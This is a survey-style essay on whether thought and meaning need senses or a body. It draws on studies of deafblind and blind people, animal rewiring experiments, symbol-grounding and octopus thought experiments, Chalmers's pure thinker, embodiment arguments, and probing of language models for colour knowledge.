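One of the four students, Alexander Suvorov, also disputed the idea that deafblind people live in a different mental world. In *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, Bakhurst and Padden (1991) summarise his argument that everyone, including people who see and hear, needs creative imagination to form a picture of reality. A deafblind person's reliance on imagination therefore does not make his conception of the world different in kind.

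### What "look" means to a blind child

Earning a degree is a coarse measure of what a missing sense takes away, and experiments with blind people give more detail. In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) followed three children, blind from birth, from about 18 months to age five. After a mild initial delay, their speech developed at the usual rate and in the usual way.

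The blind children used words such as "look" and "see" from about 30 months, as sighted children do. To find out what the words meant to them, the researchers gave instructions to one blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When told to touch a table, all of them tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind child kept her head still and ran her hands over its surface. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when told that she could now look, she explored it. For her, "look" meant to explore with the sense she mainly used to identify objects. Another blind child, tested later in a similar way, also explored objects by hand when told to look at them.

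The girl knew that "see" meant something different for other people. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned around to show the back of her trousers. When told to make sure that her mother couldn't see an object, she put her body between her mother and the object. By the age of three, she had worked out that sight acts at a distance, has a direction and can be blocked.

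Landau and Gleitman searched 15 hours of videotape for the source of this knowledge. As they first suspected, the mother said "look" and "see" mainly when an object was within the child's reach, but the same was true of nearly every other verb she used, so this couldn't distinguish "look" from "put". Among her common verbs, however, only "look" and "see" appeared before a whole clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". No one says "Let's put if Granny's home". This difference fits the fact that people perceive events as well as objects. Together with the nearness of objects, such patterns in sentence structure were enough to separate each common verb from all the others. The analysis shows that the information was available in the mother's speech, but it cannot prove that the child used it.

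Children can also learn about space without sight. The blind child in *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* walked certain paths between objects in an unfamiliar layout and could then go directly between objects along routes she had never taken. Language can't explain this skill. She must have combined the distances and turns of her own walks into some knowledge of the whole layout.

### What blind adults know about how animals look

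The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person told that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact but think that "yellow" referred to the flower's texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested how much blind people know about things they rarely get to touch. The study compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people online as a reference group.

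The participants ranked animals by size and by height, and sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur, and picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the others.

Blind and sighted participants shared a lot of knowledge about animals. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos, and almost everyone said pigeons have feathers. The differences appeared among similar animals. Sighted participants consistently judged bears larger than cows and giraffes taller than elephants, but blind participants did not.

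To compare the sorting, Kim and colleagues calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two sets of figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked all the pairs identically. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

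| Feature | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. They should have agreed most about it if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is.

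The mistakes fit this explanation. About a third of blind participants said elephants have fur, and half said hippos do, as expected if they knew that most mammals are furry. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted participants said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

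Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours*, objected that people don't always describe a feature that is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the usual one, because people say "white elephant" but rarely say "grey elephant". Blind people who learned only from descriptions would therefore also get animal colours wrong. They add that people must learn that an ostrich is a bird, probably from language. Their objection weakens the argument from the table, but it doesn't explain why blind participants chose the giraffe. That choice looks much more like inference than like a remembered description.

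Locke's idea may also be partly right. Blind people know shapes by touch, so a word like "round", unlike "white", connects to something they have felt. Kim and colleagues say their data cannot fully rule out this explanation for the poor agreement on colour.

### Colour without sight

A second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), examined inferences about colour itself in 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, compared with practically all the sighted ones, according to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match.

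The participants then imagined an island with unknown objects, such as a green gem that its people used for power. They guessed whether the next object of the same type would have the same colour. Nobody had seen these objects or heard them described before, so they could not answer from memory. The two groups again answered alike. Both expected the same colour for natural objects and for artificial ones whose colour serves a purpose.

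Some blind participants also named colours that sighted people would call wrong, but gave good explanations for them. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, which discusses whether language can be understood without sensory experience, Trott reports that some thought polar bears were black to absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin beneath their fur.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair. Both groups estimated that this object had more colours. Their estimates also correlated closely with other people's ratings of how helpful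 it was for each object to have many colours (0.84 for sighted participants and 0.82 for blind ones). One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract children's attention, while a sighted participant referred to the books at home.

Language therefore supplies both facts that nobody could infer, such as that American school buses are yellow, and knowledge about kinds of things and their purposes, from which people infer the rest. Blind people mainly miss details that are neither talked about nor predictable. Touch makes up for some of this with objects they can handle. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025), blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for things too big to handle, but just as many for objects they could hold.

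### Sending sight to the hearing part of the brain

The brain might cope with a missing sense because its sensory regions all learn in much the same way. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, performs the same basic operation, and that the parts differ mainly in what they are connected to.

In *Experimentally Induced Visual Projections into Auditory Thalamus and Cortex* (1988), Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the auditory relay from its usual input. The fibres grew into the auditory relay, which then passed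 visual signals to the auditory cortex.

Cells there came to respond to light. Sur's group later found that many responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, and that neighbouring cells tended to respond best to similar angles. The arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

In *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use these signals. They rewired one half of each ferret's brain and left the other half normal. They then trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the light only where the normal half would process it. When they showed the light on the other side, where the signal would reach the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. The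 animals had treated the new signals as something seen, although their vision on that side was less sharp than normal.

These results make it plausible that different regions of the cortex share a common learning method. They also suggest that what a region learns depends heavily on the structure of its input. If the same holds for machines, a system without a camera lacks only the information the camera would have provided, not the ability to learn from other data. But the experiment swapped one sense for another in regions that already had a similar layout of cells, in animals young enough for their nerves to regrow.

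Studies of blind people suggest that the cortex is flexible, but also that some of its organisation doesn't depend on sight. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language. This may help them with complicated sentences, though they might just have had more practice relying on words alone. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* reports that, in blind people, part of this region sorts sounds into some of the same categories it uses for images in sighted people, though it represents animals less distinctly. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* finds that other brain areas that specialise in living things also do so in blind people. The cortex seems to start with connections that favour certain categories, so it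 is a poor example of a learner that starts with no structure.

### Seeing through the skin

Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues rerouted a sense in people without surgery. For *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969), they fitted a chair with a grid of 400 small vibrating points that pressed against the sitter's back. A television camera controlled the points, turning patterns of light and dark into patterns of vibration. With practice, blind participants could recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup, and judge which of several objects was nearest.

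The grid had 400 points, compared with about a million nerve fibres from each human eye, and gave nothing like normal vision. It was still useful because the participants could point the camera where they wanted. They came to perceive objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but tended to feel a pattern on their backs when someone else moved it. This suggests that the brain learned what the vibrations meant from how they changed with the person's own movements.

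### One kitten walked and the other rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein had separated the effects of movement and sight a few years earlier, in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark for most of their early lives. Each pair in the main group spent three hours a day in a drum with vertical stripes on its wall. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of a pivoting arm. The other sat in a small basket at the opposite end, and a mechanism copied the first kitten's movements to the basket. Both kittens had the same senses and saw roughly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

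The researchers then tested how well the kittens used their eyes. The walkers stretched out their paws when a person lowered them towards a table, and blinked when an object came at them. When placed on a bridge between a shallow drop and one that looked deep but was covered with glass, they stepped down on the shallow side. The riders did neither, and chose the two sides of the bridge about equally often. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

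The two kittens in each pair had the same senses, so adding more would not have removed the difference between them. In terms of the loop described earlier, the riders' observations did not depend on their actions, so they could not learn what their actions led to. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of action than for the value of having more senses. *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* (Kremelberg, 2019) makes a similar argument about robots, that adding sensors is not enough because perception depends on movement. The paper's stronger claim, that general intelligence requires a body, goes well beyond the evidence from the kittens, because the riders had failed to learn to guide their limbs by sight, a skill that only something with limbs would need.

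Another possible explanation is that the riders paid less attention, since nothing they saw mattered to them. In *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* (1988), Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk around but had moving toys to watch also learned to avoid a drop. Walking may therefore be a good way to learn about depth, but not the only one.

### Animals with more senses than people

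Many animals have senses that people lack. Sharks detect the weak electric fields of their prey, pit vipers sense infrared heat, bats find insects by echolocation, and many birds see ultraviolet light and navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. Helen Keller had fewer senses than any of these animals, but she could achieve goals across a far wider range of tasks.

Extra channels don't always improve the sense they belong to. Mantis shrimps have about twelve types of colour receptor, compared with three in most people. *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp* (2014), by Hanne Thoen and colleagues, reports that shrimps trained to choose a colour for food failed to distinguish wavelengths less than about 12 to 25 nanometres apart. People can distinguish differences of 1 to 4 nanometres across much of the spectrum, because the brain makes fine comparisons between the three types of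 signal. The shrimp may instead identify a colour by which receptors respond, a method that needs less processing.

These comparisons are enough to reject the idea that having many senses by itself produces general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that an extra sense adds nothing, because a shark also differs from a person in its brain, social life and lack of language. Developers can make a fairer comparison by using machines that differ in only one sensory channel.

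### Why the human cases are only a partial guide to machines

Keller's education shows that a person can become generally intelligent without sight or hearing after infancy. This limits how wide a range of senses is necessary, but only for a learner who has everything else she had, including a body and the senses of touch, smell and taste. Efimov and colleagues stress that deafblind children always go from practical skills to gestures before they learn speech or braille, and that they use touch and gesture throughout their lives. They add language to a great deal of physical experience, and no case here involves a person with only language.

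Evolution had also shaped the brains of the people in these studies to learn from a human body and, probably, to learn language. The ferrets' auditory cortex had likewise evolved over a long line of animals that could hear. A neural network that starts with random weights has to get that structure from its design or its data, so the number of senses a child can do without is a poor guide to how many the network can do without.

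Blind people's knowledge of the visible world depends on living among people who can see. If nobody had ever been able to see, a mother would have had no reason to say "Let's see what kind of cheese you want", and a blind child could not have learned what "see" meant from her sentences. A text-only model also benefits from what sighted people have written. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave colour estimates broadly like those of the people Hauptman and colleagues tested, but they point out that such a model has far more text and memory than any person, so it could produce similar answers in a different way. Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable at all.

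## The argument over whether thought needs senses

No human case shows whether language alone is enough for a learner, so philosophers and AI researchers have argued the question mainly through imagined cases. Those who think language is not enough imagine a student with only a dictionary, or an octopus that taps into a telegraph cable. Their opponents imagine a mind that has never sensed anything, or a program that earns money online.

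### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. A person who already spoke another language might eventually manage by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts. They could count how often words occur and guess what the writers were likely to discuss. But Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, even with all of Chinese literature to study.

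The learner stands for a symbolic AI program, the kind that Brooks also criticised. Harnad's argument has three premises:

1. The program handles its symbols purely by their shape.
2. A symbol's shape is arbitrary. The word "horse" does not resemble a horse.
3. Connections between symbols, however many there are, cannot give any of them a meaning.

It follows that the symbols mean something only to the people who read them, as the words in a book do. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the dictionary is the main support for that premise. The premise is convincing for a word like "horse" but less so for "seven" or "therefore", because much of their meaning may lie in how they connect to other symbols.

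*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a learner can escape the circle of definitions by learning enough of the defining words in some other way. Harnad proposes that these first words are learned through the senses. When someone looks at a horse, the brain forms an internal copy of the pattern on the retina, which is enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise the animal as a horse, the brain must also pick out the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else that might be mistaken for a horse. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples. The word "horse" is then connected to the world, and so are words defined using it and other connected words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. A learner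 therefore needs direct experience of only some of the things it can talk about.

Harnad limited his claim in two ways that matter for language models. He wrote that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general, because users have no reason to ask for more from a program that does its job with meaningless symbols. He did suspect that robots and vision systems would work better with grounded ones. He also exempted neural networks, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. It is unclear whether this exemption covers text-only language models, which are neural networks but receive only symbols, whereas the networks he had in mind learned from sensory patterns.

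Harnad developed his problem from the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself answering Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the characters. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle aimed this argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Searle's argument, unlike Harnad's, gives no reason to equip machines with senses. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises Searle's view that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the man in the room as further symbols.

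### The octopus on the cable

Thirty years after Harnad, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.

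One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be friendly and coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, all she has. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is.

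Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things a speaker may intend to communicate, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to communicate i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it on working out which window the speaker wants open. The argument then runs as follows:

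1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
2. The octopus, like a text-only model, learns only from form.
3. Form does not contain enough information to recover the relation.

Therefore, neither the octopus nor the model can learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predict that any such system will fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence.

The first premise is mostly a definition, so the dispute is about the third. Bender and Koller defend it with simpler cases. In one, a model studies all the Java code on a public website but never sees what any program does when it runs. It would be absurd to expect the model to run a program correctly. In another, a model studies English text and photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair because the training data lack the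 information the tests require, and say that this is their point.

Bender and Koller are less convincing when they answer the objection that a model sees an enormous amount of text. They argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that finds a rule doesn't have to memorise every case. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers she has never seen. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that Bender and Koller expected arithmetic to be beyond a model trained only on form, and that researchers later taught small language models to add whole numbers. This counts against the prediction, though addition is a favourable case for the model because the patterns of digits contain the rule for adding, whereas the letters of "coconut" don't show what a coconut looks like.

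Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, compares the octopus to astronomers, who for centuries predicted the movements of the stars without knowing what caused them. Many theories fit the observations, and astronomers could prefer the simplest. Kepler worked largely from data that Tycho Brahe had collected, so he did not need to intervene in what he studied. The octopus might likewise consider every possible theory of the world above the water and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. If it can feel the tides, it might notice which words come and go with them, and build up from there to words for physics. Guerzhoy calls this a kind of cheating, because the octopus and the islanders would then be observing the same thing, and asks whether constants such as π could serve the same purpose.

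The comparison with astronomers shows that a passive observer can learn how a hidden world is structured. But astronomers could see the stars and already had ideas of distance and motion, so they were more like cryptologists than people learning a first language. A simple theory of the messages might also have gaps that no amount of text could fill. The octopus could learn that coconuts are hard, that they grow on trees and that people throw them, and still be unable to pick one out from a row of objects.

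In 2019, Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better in conversation. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test. Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. The study's result does not refute the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller can always ask for a more sensitive test, and because human feedback gives modern chatbots information beyond the form of text. Bender and Koller had already conceded that some grounding can come from such additions, such as the tests programmers often include in Java code to state what output a program should give for a certain input.

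Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. Television provides pictures and sound but no one to interact with, so these findings do not show that the senses are what matters. The passive kittens in Held and Hein's experiment had a similar disadvantage.

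### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers reduces one version of the case against language models to two premises:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Thought requires senses.

One argument that language models do not think rests on two premises, that they lack senses and that thought requires senses. The first depends on what counts as a sense, because text is also input from outside. Chalmers concentrates on the second and interprets it generously, as requiring only that a thinker was able to sense at some time, so a person who loses every sense could go on thinking. He also counts any of three things as sensing: input from outside, sensory experience, and picture-like representations such as mental images.

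Chalmers proposes a counterexample to the premise, a pure thinker that can think but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. Such a being would only have to be possible to refute the premise. He traces the idea to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully grown and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they did not touch. Avicenna thought this man would know he existed without knowing he had a body. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

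A pure thinker could do arithmetic, and might prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers sees no obstacle to its thinking "I think, therefore I am", because the ideas of self, thought and existence don't seem to depend on any particular sense. With the concepts of cause and law, it could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, or that the world contains quantities related by certain equations. If it could also observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them.

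The pure thinker's grasp of other things would be incomplete. Chalmers compares its idea of red to that of Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room. The pure thinker would also lack a full concept of pain, loudness or dancing, and could not know how to ride a bicycle. It could think of space as a mathematical structure, but probably not as people experience it. It could think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, only through a description that happened to fit him.

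Language would remove this last limit. Chalmers imagines adding the ability to read and write, which makes the pure thinker more like a language model. After reading enough about Obama, it could think about him, much as people think about historical figures they have never met. His name would have reached it through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Reading about red would still give it only the partial understanding that Mary had in her room.

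Chalmers's account directly challenges the octopus argument. It implies that if the octopus could think at all, its messages about coconuts could refer to coconuts even if it couldn't recognise one. Bender and Koller could accept that and still say the octopus couldn't help fend off the bear.

### How much the pure thinker proves

Chalmers argues that if a situation seems conceivable, it is possible unless something defeats the inference. The most serious threat to this inference would be a hidden essence of thought. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could imagine water without hydrogen, but they were really imagining another liquid that resembled water. Researchers might similarly discover that all thinking depends on a process that requires senses.

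He considers five theories that could have this effect. In each, a different thing forms part of thinking: sensory representations, links to the environment, outside tools such as notebooks, the body, or bodily action. Each theory has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. Only a strong version would rule out the pure thinker, and he finds that the evidence generally supports the weak ones. For example, psychologists have good evidence that the concept of red involves sensory representations, but the evidence suggests that mathematical concepts do not.

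This is a reasonable reply to those theories, but the general principle is less secure. Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Both its truth and its falsehood seem conceivable, yet one of them is impossible for reasons nobody knows. Failing to find something that rules out a possibility is therefore weak evidence that nothing does. Chalmers calls his arguments "far from conclusive" and allows that someone may yet discover a hidden essence that connects at least human thought to the senses.

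The example also assumes part of what is in dispute. Harnad could say that a machine proving theorems about primes is only manipulating symbols. Chalmers avoids this objection by making his pure thinker conscious, so that it experiences reasoning, but nobody knows whether any machine we could build would be like it.

Even if a pure thinker is possible, it might be unable to develop without senses. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. Avicenna's man avoids this problem because he is created fully developed, but a language model has to acquire whatever concepts it has from its training. A critic could therefore concede that a pure thinker is possible and still claim that training on text does not produce thought. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

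### Grounding without a body

Chalmers asks what thought requires, while Ma and Narayanan ask what intelligence requires. They collected five definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and looked for properties that would satisfy all of them. They settled on four, and argue that none requires a body:

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it does not need a body |
|---|---|---|
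| Motivation | Yes, to rank some situations above others | Staying alive is one difficult goal, and a digital world could supply others |
| Prediction | No | Language models already predict text very well |
| Understanding of causes | Yes, through feedback on the agent's actions | The environment must follow consistent rules but need not be physical |
| Learning from experience | Yes, to tell success from failure | Programs have learned games such as chess and Go by trial and error |

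Their imagined agent, which sells bug fixes and small programs online, would have all four. They assume it has practically unlimited computing power and energy, and its human helper contributes no ideas.

The argument does not establish that one agent without a body could combine all four properties across a wide range of tasks. Each existing system used as an example has only some of them. A game program learns from experience, but in a world with a few fixed rules, and a language model can predict text without acting at all. The conclusion assumes that the four properties would still work together in an environment as open as the internet. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about engineering that does not follow from the definitions.

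One of the three objections Ma and Narayanan answer is that computers have bodies too, since they are made of metal and silicon. They reply that the same program gives the same result on any suitable computer, so its hardware is not part of the computation. This is fair, but it concerns the machine that runs the program, not any cameras or arms attached to it.

A second group of critics says that digital data are too poor to stand in for reality. Ma and Narayanan point out that digital samples can capture a continuous signal without loss if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 cycles per second, so a little over 40,000 samples per second are enough for any sound a person can hear. But this shows only that a computer can store such a signal, not that a digital environment contains things nobody has recorded, such as the feel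 of a wet rope.

The last objection is that only a body can give an agent an intuitive grasp of physics. They reply that an agent in a digital world can be intelligent without one, and that programs have learned some physical concepts from images alone. But they concede that learning physics this way is extremely inefficient, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn it. The concession is awkward because one of their five definitions, from the AI researcher François Chollet, measures intelligence by how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. If a body makes a learner much more efficient, it also makes the learner more intelligent by that definition.

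### The case for a body

Kremelberg argues that a general intelligence should have a body as similar as possible to a human one. In the human brain, understanding language activates some of the same areas as seeing and moving, and some researchers think abstract ideas develop out of bodily ones. To ground the word "chair", a learner has to be able to recognize chairs and respond to them appropriately, for instance by sitting down.

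The evidence doesn't show that every mind needs a body to understand words. Brain areas for movement may become active during reading without being necessary for it, and a fact about how humans understand words need not apply to every possible mind. Kremelberg says only that his evidence "likely applies to all agents". He also allows that a machine's symbols might get their meaning without a body, in which case a body might still be an efficient way to provide it.

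Cheston Tan and Shantanu Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue for embodiment from the tasks that a general intelligence would face. A sentence is one person's interpretation of a situation, and it leaves most of the situation out. "Pork belly can be eaten" omits whether the meat is cooked, whether it is clean and whether the diner's religion permits it, and nobody could list every such condition. Similarly, a robot cannot plan a route through a building without accounting for its own height and how much weight the floor can bear.

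Tan and Jaiswal then argue that because there is no agreed test for general intelligence, researchers will have to be persuaded that a system has it, and that most would be persuaded only by a robot that coped with everyday life for a long time without supervision. They may be right about what would persuade researchers, but that is a different question from what makes a system intelligent. A paralysed person who could not pass this test would still have general intelligence. Their argument about robots also depends partly on which tasks general intelligence is supposed to cover, because a definition that includes physical work already assumes some way to do that work.

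Giuseppe Paolo, Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon and Balázs Kégl argue in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (2024) that the main fault of language models is that they are static. Developers choose the models' data in advance, and the models do not then revise what they know by acting and observing the results. Paolo and colleagues think this is why the models state falsehoods so fluently. They argue that an agent that had to survive in the world would learn the value of truth because mistakes would harm it.

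These arguments are most persuasive when combined into one about causes. A learner that only observes may notice that two things go together without being able to tell whether one causes the other. An agent that can act can change one thing and see whether the other follows. The physical world allows endless experiments of this kind, and the results always reflect how it works. Text is a partial substitute because people write down the results of their own experiments, but a reader cannot run an experiment that nobody reported. If this is correct, an agent needs to act on something that responds consistently, and a body is one way to do so.

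The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has long held that a body is valuable for developing general intelligence but not strictly necessary, a position between the two camps. In *AGI Preschool* (2009), he and Stephan Bugaj proposed teaching and testing early systems in a virtual or robotic preschool, where the systems could handle objects and talk to teachers. Ma and Narayanan come close to this position when they expect embodied systems to arrive first, as does Kremelberg when he says a body may just be an efficient approach.

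### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the dispute over bodies comes from differing definitions. Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it perceives, acts on and learns from its environment, such as a smart router that manages traffic on a telecommunications network. The agent that sells bug fixes is embodied by that definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's narrower one. Both sides agree that the agent must act, get feedback and learn. Tan and Jaiswal's definition allows a virtual body, but the demonstration they ask for takes place in the real world, so they disagree with Ma and Narayanan about more than definitions.

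"Grounding" varies just as much:

| | What grounds a symbol | Can text alone provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | An ability, learned through the senses, to pick out what the symbol stands for | No |
| Bender and Koller | A link to what speakers intend to communicate about things outside language | No |
| Ma and Narayanan | A consistent value based on something outside the symbols, including human feedback | They leave this open |
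| Chalmers | For reference, a causal chain through other speakers | Yes, for many words, if the system can think |

A chatbot could be grounded in Chalmers's sense but not in Harnad's, even if the two agreed on how it works and what it can do. Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence needs grounding is especially hard to test because they accept so many sources of grounding. If text can provide grounding, even a text-only model might meet their condition.

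In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for a March 2023 debate, Chalmers (2023) similarly distinguishes between behaving as if one understands and having the experience of understanding. He suggests that the language models of the time may do the first without the second. Once people agree on whether a system does each, he thinks, whether it "really" understands becomes a matter of words at some point. There is no accepted way to find out whether a system has any experience, though that question is not a verbal one.

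Researchers can test the factual disagreement about behaviour. Bender and Koller expect a system that has learned only from form to fail at some tasks, however much text it reads, and Guerzhoy knows of no clear reason why it must. A fair test would ask a model trained without images or human feedback about things its training text does not describe. Researchers could also measure how much more text such a model needs than a learner that can see or act. If the gap were small for reasoning and large for physical tasks, Chalmers and Kremelberg could each be right about part of what minds do.

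## Language models trained on text alone

A text-only model has a single sensory channel, which carries only pieces of words. If Bender and Koller are right, it can learn how words go together but not how they relate to the world. Since about 2021, researchers have tested this by looking inside trained models for knowledge of colours, places, dates and board positions, and by comparing models' answers with people's.

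### Reading a model's activations

A language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. In the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. To read out a quantity from the activations, researchers fit a simple formula called a probe.

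Suppose the quantity is latitude. A researcher runs the names of thousands of cities through the model, records the activations for each name, and looks for the weights w that make this formula as accurate as possible:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + constant

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. The researcher then tries the formula on cities that played no part in the fitting, and scores it with

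R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average latitude)

A score of 1 means every prediction is exact, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the average latitude for every city.

A probe's high score shows that the activations contain information about latitude in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses this information to choose its next word. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A very flexible probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers prefer simple formulas and run the same test on scrambled data or an untrained network. The input may also reveal the answer. A city whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe, and a probe could pick up on the spelling even if the model had learned no geography.

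To deal with this last problem, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the best score one could get from simple features of the input, such as spelling. The ceiling is the best score one could get from the whole input. The probe's result is then the share of the distance between them that it covers:

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

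A score of 0.6 covers 83 percent of the distance from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7, but only 25 percent of the distance from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9.

### Colours

Colour was one of the first subjects studied, and it provides the weakest evidence. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used a chart of 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. Each sample also has three coordinates, for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. The distance between two samples in these coordinates corresponds to how different they look.

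The researchers put the 18 most common colour terms into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and ran the sentences through three text-only models. They then fitted linear probes to predict the colours' coordinates from the models' activations. Next, they shuffled the coordinates among the samples, fitted the probes again, and subtracted the second score from the first. ELECTRA, one of the three models, scored 0.78 on this measure.

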